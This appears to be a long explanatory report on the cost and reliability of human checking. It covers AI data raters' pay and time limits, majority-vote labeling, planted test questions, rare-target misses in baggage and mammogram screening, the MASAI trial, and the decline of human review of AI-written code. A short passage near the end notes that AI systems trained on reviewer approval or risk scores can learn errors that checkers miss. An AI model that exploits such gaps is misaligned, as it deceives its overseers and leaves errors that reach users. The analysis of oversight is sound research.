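GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies workers who grade and rewrite answers from Google's AI products, including Gemini. It had about 1,800 of these workers in February 2025, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025). By May, after layoffs, it had about 1,400, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025).

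In an employee-run survey in Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, generalist raters averaged $17.47 an hour, with a range of $16.00 to $19.57. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, averaged $21.85. According to the letter, some super raters hired in 2023 had started at $28 to $32. By 2025, the average premium for an advanced degree was 25%, and Mercor's average expert earned about four times as much as a super rater. Fraizer reports that the two grades of rater did the same kind of work. Of those promoted, 70% got no raise.

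The evidence on time limits is testimony from raters and union organizers, some of them in a dispute with the company, and includes no count of errors. One rater, whom the staffing firm Digitive supplied to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of her times. Another Digitive worker said a rating-project manager had warned the team to get faster or lose the work. A third described the stress of discovering halfway through a task that the time allowed was unrealistic.

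Across all employers in the survey, 69% of workers had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limit, and a third did so every week. The interviews in India showed that moderators under quotas did much the same.

A Telus worker described a harsher rule, under which the platform allowed five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and paid for five minutes even if the check took ten. At $14 an hour, a rater who took ten minutes would earn $1.17, or $7 an hour. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, paid workers extra for finding more.

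Instructions can lower the standard of checking too. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines for people who rated Bard, Google's earlier chatbot: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Raters were told to use what they knew or a quick web search, and one example in the training documents concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google had encouraged raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began telling them to rate the parts they understood.

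Google told Eidelson and Fraizer that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for the raters' working conditions. Google also told Eidelson that it audits its suppliers. GlobalLogic declined Fraizer's request for comment.

This evidence warrants caution because the survey reached workers through social media and worker networks, which may overrepresent people with grievances, and because raters can't easily tell which of their hurried judgments were wrong. The complaint is still plausible for fact-checking, where raters may need a few extra minutes to open a source. Google could settle the question cheaply by planting errors in a few hundred answers and giving some raters five minutes and others fifteen.

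Short time limits might be sensible, because a developer can have three people each do a five-minute check for the price of one fifteen-minute check. At the average generalist's wage, a five-minute check costs $1.46 and a fifteen-minute check costs $4.37.

### Three labels instead of one

Repeated labeling means asking several annotators the same question and taking the majority answer. Suppose three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

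0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If annotators each choose correctly between two labels 80% of the time and make errors independently, the majority label is correct 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 94.2% with five. If each label costs $1.50, labeling 10,000 items once costs $15,000 and leaves about 2,000 wrong. Labeling each item three times costs $45,000 and leaves about 1,040 wrong, so each error avoided costs about $31. Going from three labels to five costs another $30,000 and removes about 460 more errors, at about $65 each.

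Buying a third label only when the first two disagree costs less than always buying three and gives the same majority answer. Two such annotators agree 68% of the time, so the average item needs 2.32 labels.

Majority voting works only if annotators are right more often than not. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, as might happen with a plausible but false legal argument, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that further. As a rough comparison, five generalists at $17.47 an hour cost about $87, close to Mercor's average of $90 for one expert. On questions that each generalist gets right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time, so the expert would have to be more accurate than that to be the better buy. On questions that most generalists get wrong,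 hiring more of them can't replace the expert.

The assumption that annotators make errors independently is the weak point, as it is when two reviewers check the same items. In the next table, each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but there is a certain share of items that all of them get wrong.

| Items that fool everyone | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five | How often two annotators agree |
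|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 82% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

If 10% of items are misleading, using three annotators instead of one raises accuracy by 6.9 percentage points rather than 9.6, and a panel of any size can't exceed 90%. If 20% are misleading, three annotators cost three times as much as one and don't improve accuracy.

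As with moderators' accuracy scores, high agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. Agreement is highest in the bottom row, where one label in five is wrong and repeated labeling is useless. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because people can reasonably prefer different answers. A former Outlier worker said the platform's projects were subjective, although the company liked to call them objective.

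The accented recordings in the experiment by Ho and colleagues suggest that errors can cluster on particular words. For more than 80% of the words, the share of workers who got the word right was nearly the same with or without the chance to earn a bonus. The difficulty seems to have come from the words themselves, so a fourth or fifth listener would probably have gotten the same ones wrong.

### Known-answer questions

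A buyer can identify careless annotators by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. These questions are the annotation equivalent of planted errors. Ho and colleagues used this method in their transcription tasks, telling workers that half of the audio clips would be checked against a correct transcript, but not which half.

An annotator who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions has a 17% chance of passing a test with ten known-answer questions and a pass mark of seven. An honest annotator who is right 80% of the time passes 88% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, those figures are 6% and 91%, so about one honest annotator in eleven still fails. If the 20 questions are spread among 200 paid items, the test takes up a tenth of the labeling budget, which is much less than it costs to collect three labels for every item.

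A high pass mark is harder to apply fairly. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate, and a GlobalLogic worker described the same target for rating AI answers. Suppose a rater is right 97% of the time and the company scores 20 items a week. One mistake lowers the score to 95%, and this rater will make at least one mistake in 46% of weeks. A company that acts on such scores will punish good raters for bad luck. The penalty can be serious. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of workers had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended.

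Like other planted errors, test questions should be as hard as the real work, but someone must first establish the right answers, which is easiest for simple items. A Telus worker said the company scored raters on quality-control tasks every week but trained them only for routine cases. Hard questions need an expert to write them, and an hour spent establishing one answer costs $90 at Mercor's average rate. The buyer can then reuse the question with hundreds of annotators until they start to recognize it.

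Known-answer questions are worse at catching annotators who hand the task to an AI model than those who click at random. A capable model answers the easy questions correctly, so its user passes and may score higher than an honest colleague. If three annotators consult the same model, the buyer pays all three for the same opinion, and their perfect agreement will look like a sign of quality. Known-answer questions can expose this only if they include some that current models get wrong and a competent person gets right. Those questions are expensive to write, and the buyer has to replace them as models improve.

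## Baggage and cancer screening: looking for rare targets

Airport baggage screeners and radiologists who read mammograms look for targets that are almost never there. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Attention falls during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Separately, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a shift, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

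Early vigilance experiments used signals that lasted only a moment, so anyone whose mind wandered lost the chance to respond. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Tired reviewers may still look less carefully, but those experiments don't directly show how often they miss targets in bags or mammograms.

### How rarity changes the miss rate

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes the best-known experiment on rarity, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). People searched displays somewhat like the images baggage screeners see, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

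Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar test, without the feedback, on 20 young adults who had to spot a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
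| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Half the participants started with the rarest tools and half finished with them, but the order made no systematic difference. Tiredness therefore doesn't explain why misses tripled in the group without the key.

Detection gets much worse when targets are as rare as they are in real screening. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection fell as targets became rarer, following the logarithm of their frequency. The data came from a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer can therefore have a good overall detection rate and still miss most errors of a rare kind.

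### Haste, caution or giving up early

Fleck and Mitroff argue that people miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. After hundreds of displays without a target, people press "absent" almost automatically and notice the target too late. Even without feedback, participants slowed down just after a miss, which suggests that they often knew they had made a mistake. But when Wolfe's team later penalized participants for answering too fast, the participants still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff reply that the delay may have been too short to break the habit.

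A rival explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates this threshold, c, from a person's ability to tell targets from harmless items, d′:

- detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the group without a correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. Putting the group's averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 3.7 at both the highest and lowest tool frequencies, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4 as tools become rarer. By this measure, people could recognize a tool just as well when tools were rare, but were less willing to report one.

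Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold substantially and had no reliable effect on d′. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high. The result also doesn't rule out haste, because the formulas use only people's answers, and pressing "absent" out of habit produces the same figures as deciding the evidence is too weak.

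Eye-tracking supports a further explanation, that people give up the search early. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. Wolfe's later model allows for this with separate thresholds for calling an object a target and for quitting the search.

These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably depends on the job. Fleck and Mitroff cite average inspection times of 3 to 5 seconds for a bag and 30 to 90 seconds for a medical X-ray. Haste is a more plausible explanation at the airport, where a button to bring back the last bag would be a cheap precaution.

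A higher threshold can be sensible when targets are rare. If prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the odds of a target fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so a screener trying to minimize errors should demand 99 times as much evidence. Airport screeners should use a lower threshold than this because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

Training doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. A 2003 study found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, but later experiments found one in both radiologists and US airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The number of misses that rarity causes on the job is less clear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those figures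 include targets that would be hard to see at any prevalence.

### Fake threats, short shifts and second readers

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the fake threat learns immediately that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airports have mainly used the system for training and monitoring staff, who must retrain if their monthly scores fall too low. The system works like the known-answer questions that buyers give data annotators, but it may also make threats seem less rare.

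Becker and colleagues tested that possibility on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 real displays. Adding 50 test displays with feedback significantly raised detection in the real ones, whether the tests came in one burst or at random intervals, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But the students also took 8% longer to decide that a display had no T, and they had 20% more displays to search.

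The planted test images helped most with targets that resembled them. When students had to look for both T and O, detection improved most for the letter that appeared more often in the tests. An airport that plants only images of guns may therefore do little to improve the detection of explosives. Planted images may also help less than a second person would, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over double screening.

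Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the threshold when people learned the result of every decision, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Threat image projection avoids this by giving feedback on the fake threats.

Short shifts address the vigilance decrement, and they cost little if screeners can do other useful work in between, but they don't address the misses that occur because weapons are rare. Fleck and Mitroff prompted their participants to take a break after every 200 displays, which took a few minutes to complete, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

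European breast screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram, and consensus meetings settle difficult cases. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, a second reading of 1,000 mammograms takes 20 hours, or about 45 hours per additional cancer. At an assumed $150 an hour, each additional cancer found costs about $6,800, excluding consensus meetings and follow-up tests.

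The first reading is about ten times as productive as the second. Swedish double reading finds five cancers per 1,000 women, so one reader would find roughly 4.5, spending four or five hours per cancer found. The second reading may still be worth paying for, because cancers that surface between screenings generally have a worse prognosis. Double reading also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports detection rates of 70–72% between 2011 and 2016 for the German program, which uses double reading.

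### The MASAI trial

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth reading twice. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all the women.

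The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the images without them. Radiologists knew the scores throughout, and the researchers wanted this to influence them, so that they would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

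| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

In the trial, radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, they would spend 3.6 hours reading per cancer found instead of 8.4. The trial did not measure reading time directly, and this calculation leaves out the price of the software. If radiologists cost $150 an hour, the reduced reading saves about $2.74 per woman. A clinic that pays more than that per woman for the software would have to justify the difference by the additional cancers found.

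Lång and colleagues break down the results by risk score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Reading the mammograms in the top row would take about 610 hours, or 100 hours per cancer. MASAI did not test leaving them unread, which a program short of radiologists would be tempted to do. The count of six covers only cancers that a radiologist found, and those radiologists knew that the software had rated the images low-risk. The software flagged the 1.2% of examinations it rated riskiest, which contained more than half the cancers found. Radiologists recalled only 39% of those women, so their decisions prevented many false alarms.

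Detecting more cancers is not always better, because some grow so slowly that they would never do harm. The additional cancers included 53 invasive ones and 23 that had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of those 23 was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is an estimated reduction of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI method passed because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*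 announced fewer missed cancers, but the difference between 82 with AI and 93 without could easily be chance.

Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Both rates are probably too high because they leave out cancers that neither screening nor the follow-up revealed. Randomization should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more known ones. Chance may account for part of that difference, but if the control group also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found only 62% of them.

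MASAI tested the sorting of mammograms together with the scores and marks, so it can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the other two. It also took place at a single reading center with mostly experienced radiologists. A larger £10 million trial starting in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

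### Why this division of labor was testable

Biopsies showed which of the recalled women had cancer, and two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. A computer assigned the women to groups at random after their scans, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. Careful radiologists therefore could not end up with all the difficult cases.

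The task also stayed the same. Every woman had the same standard views on one make of machine, and the researchers used one version of the AI software throughout. The trial needed this consistency because its main result came nearly five years after the first woman enrolled. The team is storing the mammograms so it can test newer versions of the software against the known outcomes, which would be much faster than another trial.

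### Checking AI output that is rarely wrong

A reviewer who has approved 99 sound pieces of AI work in a row is in much the same position as a baggage screener, and probably has the same tendency to stop looking early, particularly when a proper check takes several minutes. The miss rates from the experiments don't carry over, because the experiments involved pictures rather than code or arguments.

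Planted errors could help with this as well as measure the detection rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with a 1% error rate, adding 421 planted errors would raise the apparent rate to 5%. At six minutes each and $50 an hour, checking them would cost about $2,100. If this led checkers to catch three more real errors, each extra error caught would cost about $700, slightly less than the original average of $714, not counting the work of writing the planted errors.

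Sorting by risk could save more if the risk score is good. In MASAI, 7% of examinations contained 85% of the cancers found. A company would need to test its own score on AI outputs with known errors to find out whether it does nearly as well. It should also keep sending a random sample of low-risk items to human reviewers, because overreliance on the score would otherwise be hard to detect.

The comparison does not hold for how targets respond to checking. Smugglers can learn what screeners overlook, but tumors do not adapt to radiologists. If a developer trains an AI system on reviewers' approval, the training can favor errors that reviewers miss, even if the system does not intend to deceive. Training on an automated risk score can likewise favor errors that the score misses, and these would collect among the items marked as safe. A detection rate measured on last year's model could then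 be badly out of date, even if the reviewers and the error rate had stayed the same.

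## Code review: reading speed, and what happened when AI wrote the code

A baggage screener decides in seconds, but a programmer who checks a colleague's code may need an hour, because a changed line can break something in a distant part of the program. Reviewers usually check a pull request, which is a change to a codebase that its author submits for review before merging. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The change's author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author then answers or revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change.

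### More than a search for errors

Programmers also review code to improve its design, teach each other, keep up with what the team is doing and share responsibility for the result. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was the main way to understand what was happening in the product.

Most of the issues reviewers raise aren't errors. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, sorted the issues from 88 formal inspections at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. They found that 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% were false alarms that led to no change.

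A firm that divides its total spending on code review by the number of bugs found will therefore overstate the cost of finding a bug. It may also mistakenly replace its reviewers with software that finds as many bugs but doesn't help anyone learn how the product works.

The median respondent to a survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time costs $600 to $1,000 per developer per week.

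### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Much of the advice on how fast to read code comes from one study. Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software, followed 50 developers at Cisco Systems for ten months, ending in May 2006. The developers worked on MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, and had to review every change with Smart Bear's tool before adding it to the code. The records cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, published the results in a book and told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that this was production code rather than an academic exercise.

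The company's own summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, gives these rules:

- Review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.
- Read no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour.
- Stop after 60 to 90 minutes.
- Expect to find about 15 defects an hour.

The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. This suggests that developers often exceeded the limit, though a few very large changes may have raised the average.

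The evidence on defects comes from only 300 of the 2,500 reviews. Mike Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the book's chapter, that the tool's defect records weren't reliable enough to use, so the researchers picked a random sample of reviews and read the discussions. They counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, a much looser standard than Porter's. Even so, 61% of the sampled reviews found no defects. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines.

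It isn't entirely clear which reviews those were. AgileConnection describes a random sample of 300 reviews in which the author had annotated the code for the reviewer. Such reviews contained unusually few defects. Smart Bear may have drawn two samples of the same size, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

A more serious problem is that the main charts plot defects found per thousand lines against the number of lines, or against reading speed. According to Conley, the study also concluded that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the review. If r is the number of defects found per hour and v the number of lines read per hour, then

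defects found per thousand lines = 1,000 · r / v

With r fixed at 15 defects an hour, a reviewer finds 50 defects per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. The curve falls even though the reviewer finds the same number of defects every hour. The same happens with the size of the change. A reviewer who spends one hour on every change finds 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change but only 15 in a 1,000-line change. The charts therefore can't show that large changes overwhelm reviewers.

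If reviewers really do find the same number of defects per hour at any reading speed, nothing special happens at 400 lines. Faster reading leaves more defects in each thousand lines, but the cost per defect caught stays the same. If faster reading also lowers the number found per hour, each defect caught costs more.

The time limit also has weak support. AgileConnection derives it from the other two rules, arguing that since nobody should review more than 400 lines, or read faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. But reading 400 lines at that speed or slower takes at least an hour. The advice may still be sound, because the chapter reported a sharp drop in results after about an hour, and Smart Bear says other studies agree.

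Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says that reviewers who follow its rules will find 70–90% of defects. The white paper doesn't show how it arrived at that figure, and the counts from Cisco include only the defects that reviewers found, not those they missed.

About 15% of submissions at Cisco came with notes from the author that guided the reviewer through the change, and the most common number of defects found in these reviews was zero. Smart Bear concluded that authors who explain their code find their own mistakes first. Conley suspected that the explanations made reviewers less critical. Smart Bear answers that reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other lines, but some reviewers can stay alert while others become less critical. The question matters more now that AI tools write fluent explanations for almost any change, whether or not a person has thought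 it through. If no one has, Smart Bear's explanation no longer applies, because no author has checked the code while explaining it.

### Experiments on code reviewers

Porter and colleagues ran their test on a live project, a compiler for programmers who worked on Lucent's telephone switches. Over 18 months they randomly assigned each piece of new code, about 300 lines on average, to one, two or four reviewers. Some pieces went to two separate teams. They also chose the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

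None of these arrangements significantly changed the number of defects found per thousand lines, but effort rose with the number of reviewers, so a four-person team cost more than a two-person team. The median effort across all inspections was 22 person-hours per thousand lines. At $100 an hour, that is $2,200 per thousand lines, or $660 for a typical piece.

The result supports using two reviewers instead of four much better than it supports using one instead of two. The researchers had agreed to stop any arrangement that put the product at risk, and they stopped using a single reviewer working alone after seven inspections because it was ineffective, so the result does not show that one reviewer is enough.

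Porter and colleagues also tried to estimate the missed defects from the overlap between reviewers' findings, but gave up because reviewers often found completely different defects, which made the formula divide by zero. They used defects found per thousand lines instead, assuming that all the code was about equally faulty. If it wasn't, differences between pieces of code could hide a real difference between teams.

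In a typical Lucent inspection, 30% of the defects were first found when the reviewers met, which also counts against Smart Bear's claim that review without meetings works just as well. Review meetings were not allowed at Cisco, and no comparison group held them. Smart Bear instead compared its counts with those from other companies' inspections, which involved different programs and probably different definitions of a defect.

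Studies that plant defects in code avoid the problem with defects per line. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, review one small and two larger changes from an open-source program, all with added defects. Participants spent a median of 84 minutes on the task and found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. This supports Smart Bear's general advice to keep changes small, but not its figure of 400 lines.

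People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, were moderately better at finding defects that required combining information from different parts of the code. Working memory made almost no difference for other defects. Baum and colleagues also tested whether presenting the code in a better order helped, but they had fewer participants than planned and could not reach a firm answer.

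Workload may matter too. In a 2015 study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers' workload and experience were associated with how often the changes they reviewed introduced bugs. The study was observational, and busy reviewers may also have received the harder changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a mid-sized software company as AI took over most of the coding. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

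The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers who were active in a given month had opened an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025, and 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, and set the change against that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred model is

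log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁ · Adoptedᵢₜ + β · log(1 + CumAIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests from developer i in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, and γₜ is anything that affected everyone that month. Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer used AI, CumAI is the number of lines of AI-written code the developer had accumulated by the previous month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain from accumulated use brought the total increase to 46% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, so the method can't show whether AI caused it.

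Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two stricter estimates of the average effect of adoption were smaller. But developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 covers less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time.

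The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the other human reviews were approvals without any comment.

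The percentages don't show how much work people were still doing, so the next table applies them to a company whose pull requests rise from 1,000 to 3,100.

| Human review received | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 |

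When the volume tripled, reviewers commented on only about two-thirds more pull requests than before. The number of reviewers grew by half, and the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Careful checking grew less than the volume did. People approved more changes without comment, and nine times as many changes were merged without any human review.

Careful review also became slower. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved code to the final decision on pull requests. Among those with a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least about 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell mainly because fewer changes went through careful review.

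By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Labeled pull requests drew 9% more human comments than unlabeled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the decision, but did not go through more rounds of revision. He et al. take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code, rather than that authors had more to fix, but the labeled changes may also have been more complex in ways the comparison did not control for.

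### What the flat revert rate can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary. Most reviews at Cisco found nothing, and most of the issues found at Lucent weren't defects. The company had also replaced some human review with AI review, which may have caught the same errors. The revert figures are consistent with this.

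The weakness of this argument is that the company kept approving around half of all pull requests without comment and cut the share that received written comments. If any human review could be dropped without missing more errors, it was probably the silent approvals.

Reverts are also a very coarse measure. A revert happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands doesn't produce a revert. AI also makes repairs easier to write, which could lower the revert rate without improving quality.

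An invented example shows how little the revert rate might change. Suppose that 5% of pull requests contain a serious error, that reviews with written comments catch 40% of these errors, and that other reviews catch none. Before the change, 4.22% of pull requests are merged with an error. When the share of pull requests that get comments falls from 39% to 21%, this rises to 4.58%. If one in ten of these errors eventually leads to a revert, the revert rate rises from 0.42% to 0.46%, a difference that ordinary monthly variation would hide. But the number of errors that get through rises from 42 to 142, mostly because there are three times as many pull requests. An AI reviewer that caught 8% of the remaining errors would make up for the loss of human comments, but not for the extra volume.

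The company's own figures give one reason for concern. He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have been for old bugs that nobody had had time to fix, or for new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers had no records that would distinguish the two, so they could conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

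A better test would randomly assign similar changes to AI review alone or to AI and human review, then count the incidents over the following year. Nearly 1,000 of every 3,100 pull requests at the company already went without human review, so the test would have added few new risks.

### Review rates in open-source AI code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, but outsiders can see little of how this affects review inside those companies. Bodkin and colleagues instead studied public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code, in more than 2,000 projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no use of AI, with the nine months to June 2026.

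| Type of pull request | Share with human review |
|---|---|
| All, early 2024 | about 80% |
| No detected AI use, late 2025 to mid-2026 | about 80% |
| Detected AI use, late 2025 to mid-2026 | about 8 points lower |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | about 50% |
| High-volume accounts, late 2025 to mid-2026 | below 30% |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, typically with the help of automation. Their review rate falls less, to about 40%, if only projects that were active throughout are included. The gap between AI-written and other pull requests disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

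Outside those accounts, people still opened and approved most changes, but they commented on them much less. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The rest almost certainly include AI-written code too, since the researchers could detect AI only where it left a trace.

Over the same period, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Comments per line fell to about 40% of their earlier level, so the total number of comments stayed roughly the same. This is only an approximation, because the two figures cover slightly different sets of pull requests, but it matches the study by He and colleagues, in which the median reviewer kept commenting on three changes a month. In both cases, human attention hardly grew with the amount of code.

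Fewer comments per line doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read less carefully. AI-written code can be wordier and may contain fewer of the small style faults that reviewers used to comment on. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions such as design and purpose. But 47% said they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often.

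### Why AI reviewers don't empty the queue

Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, had more review work after they began using an AI reviewer, even though a tool that deals with simple problems should leave people less to do. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025 or early 2026 with others who had not yet done so. After the change, the adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with about 14% more review comments on each.

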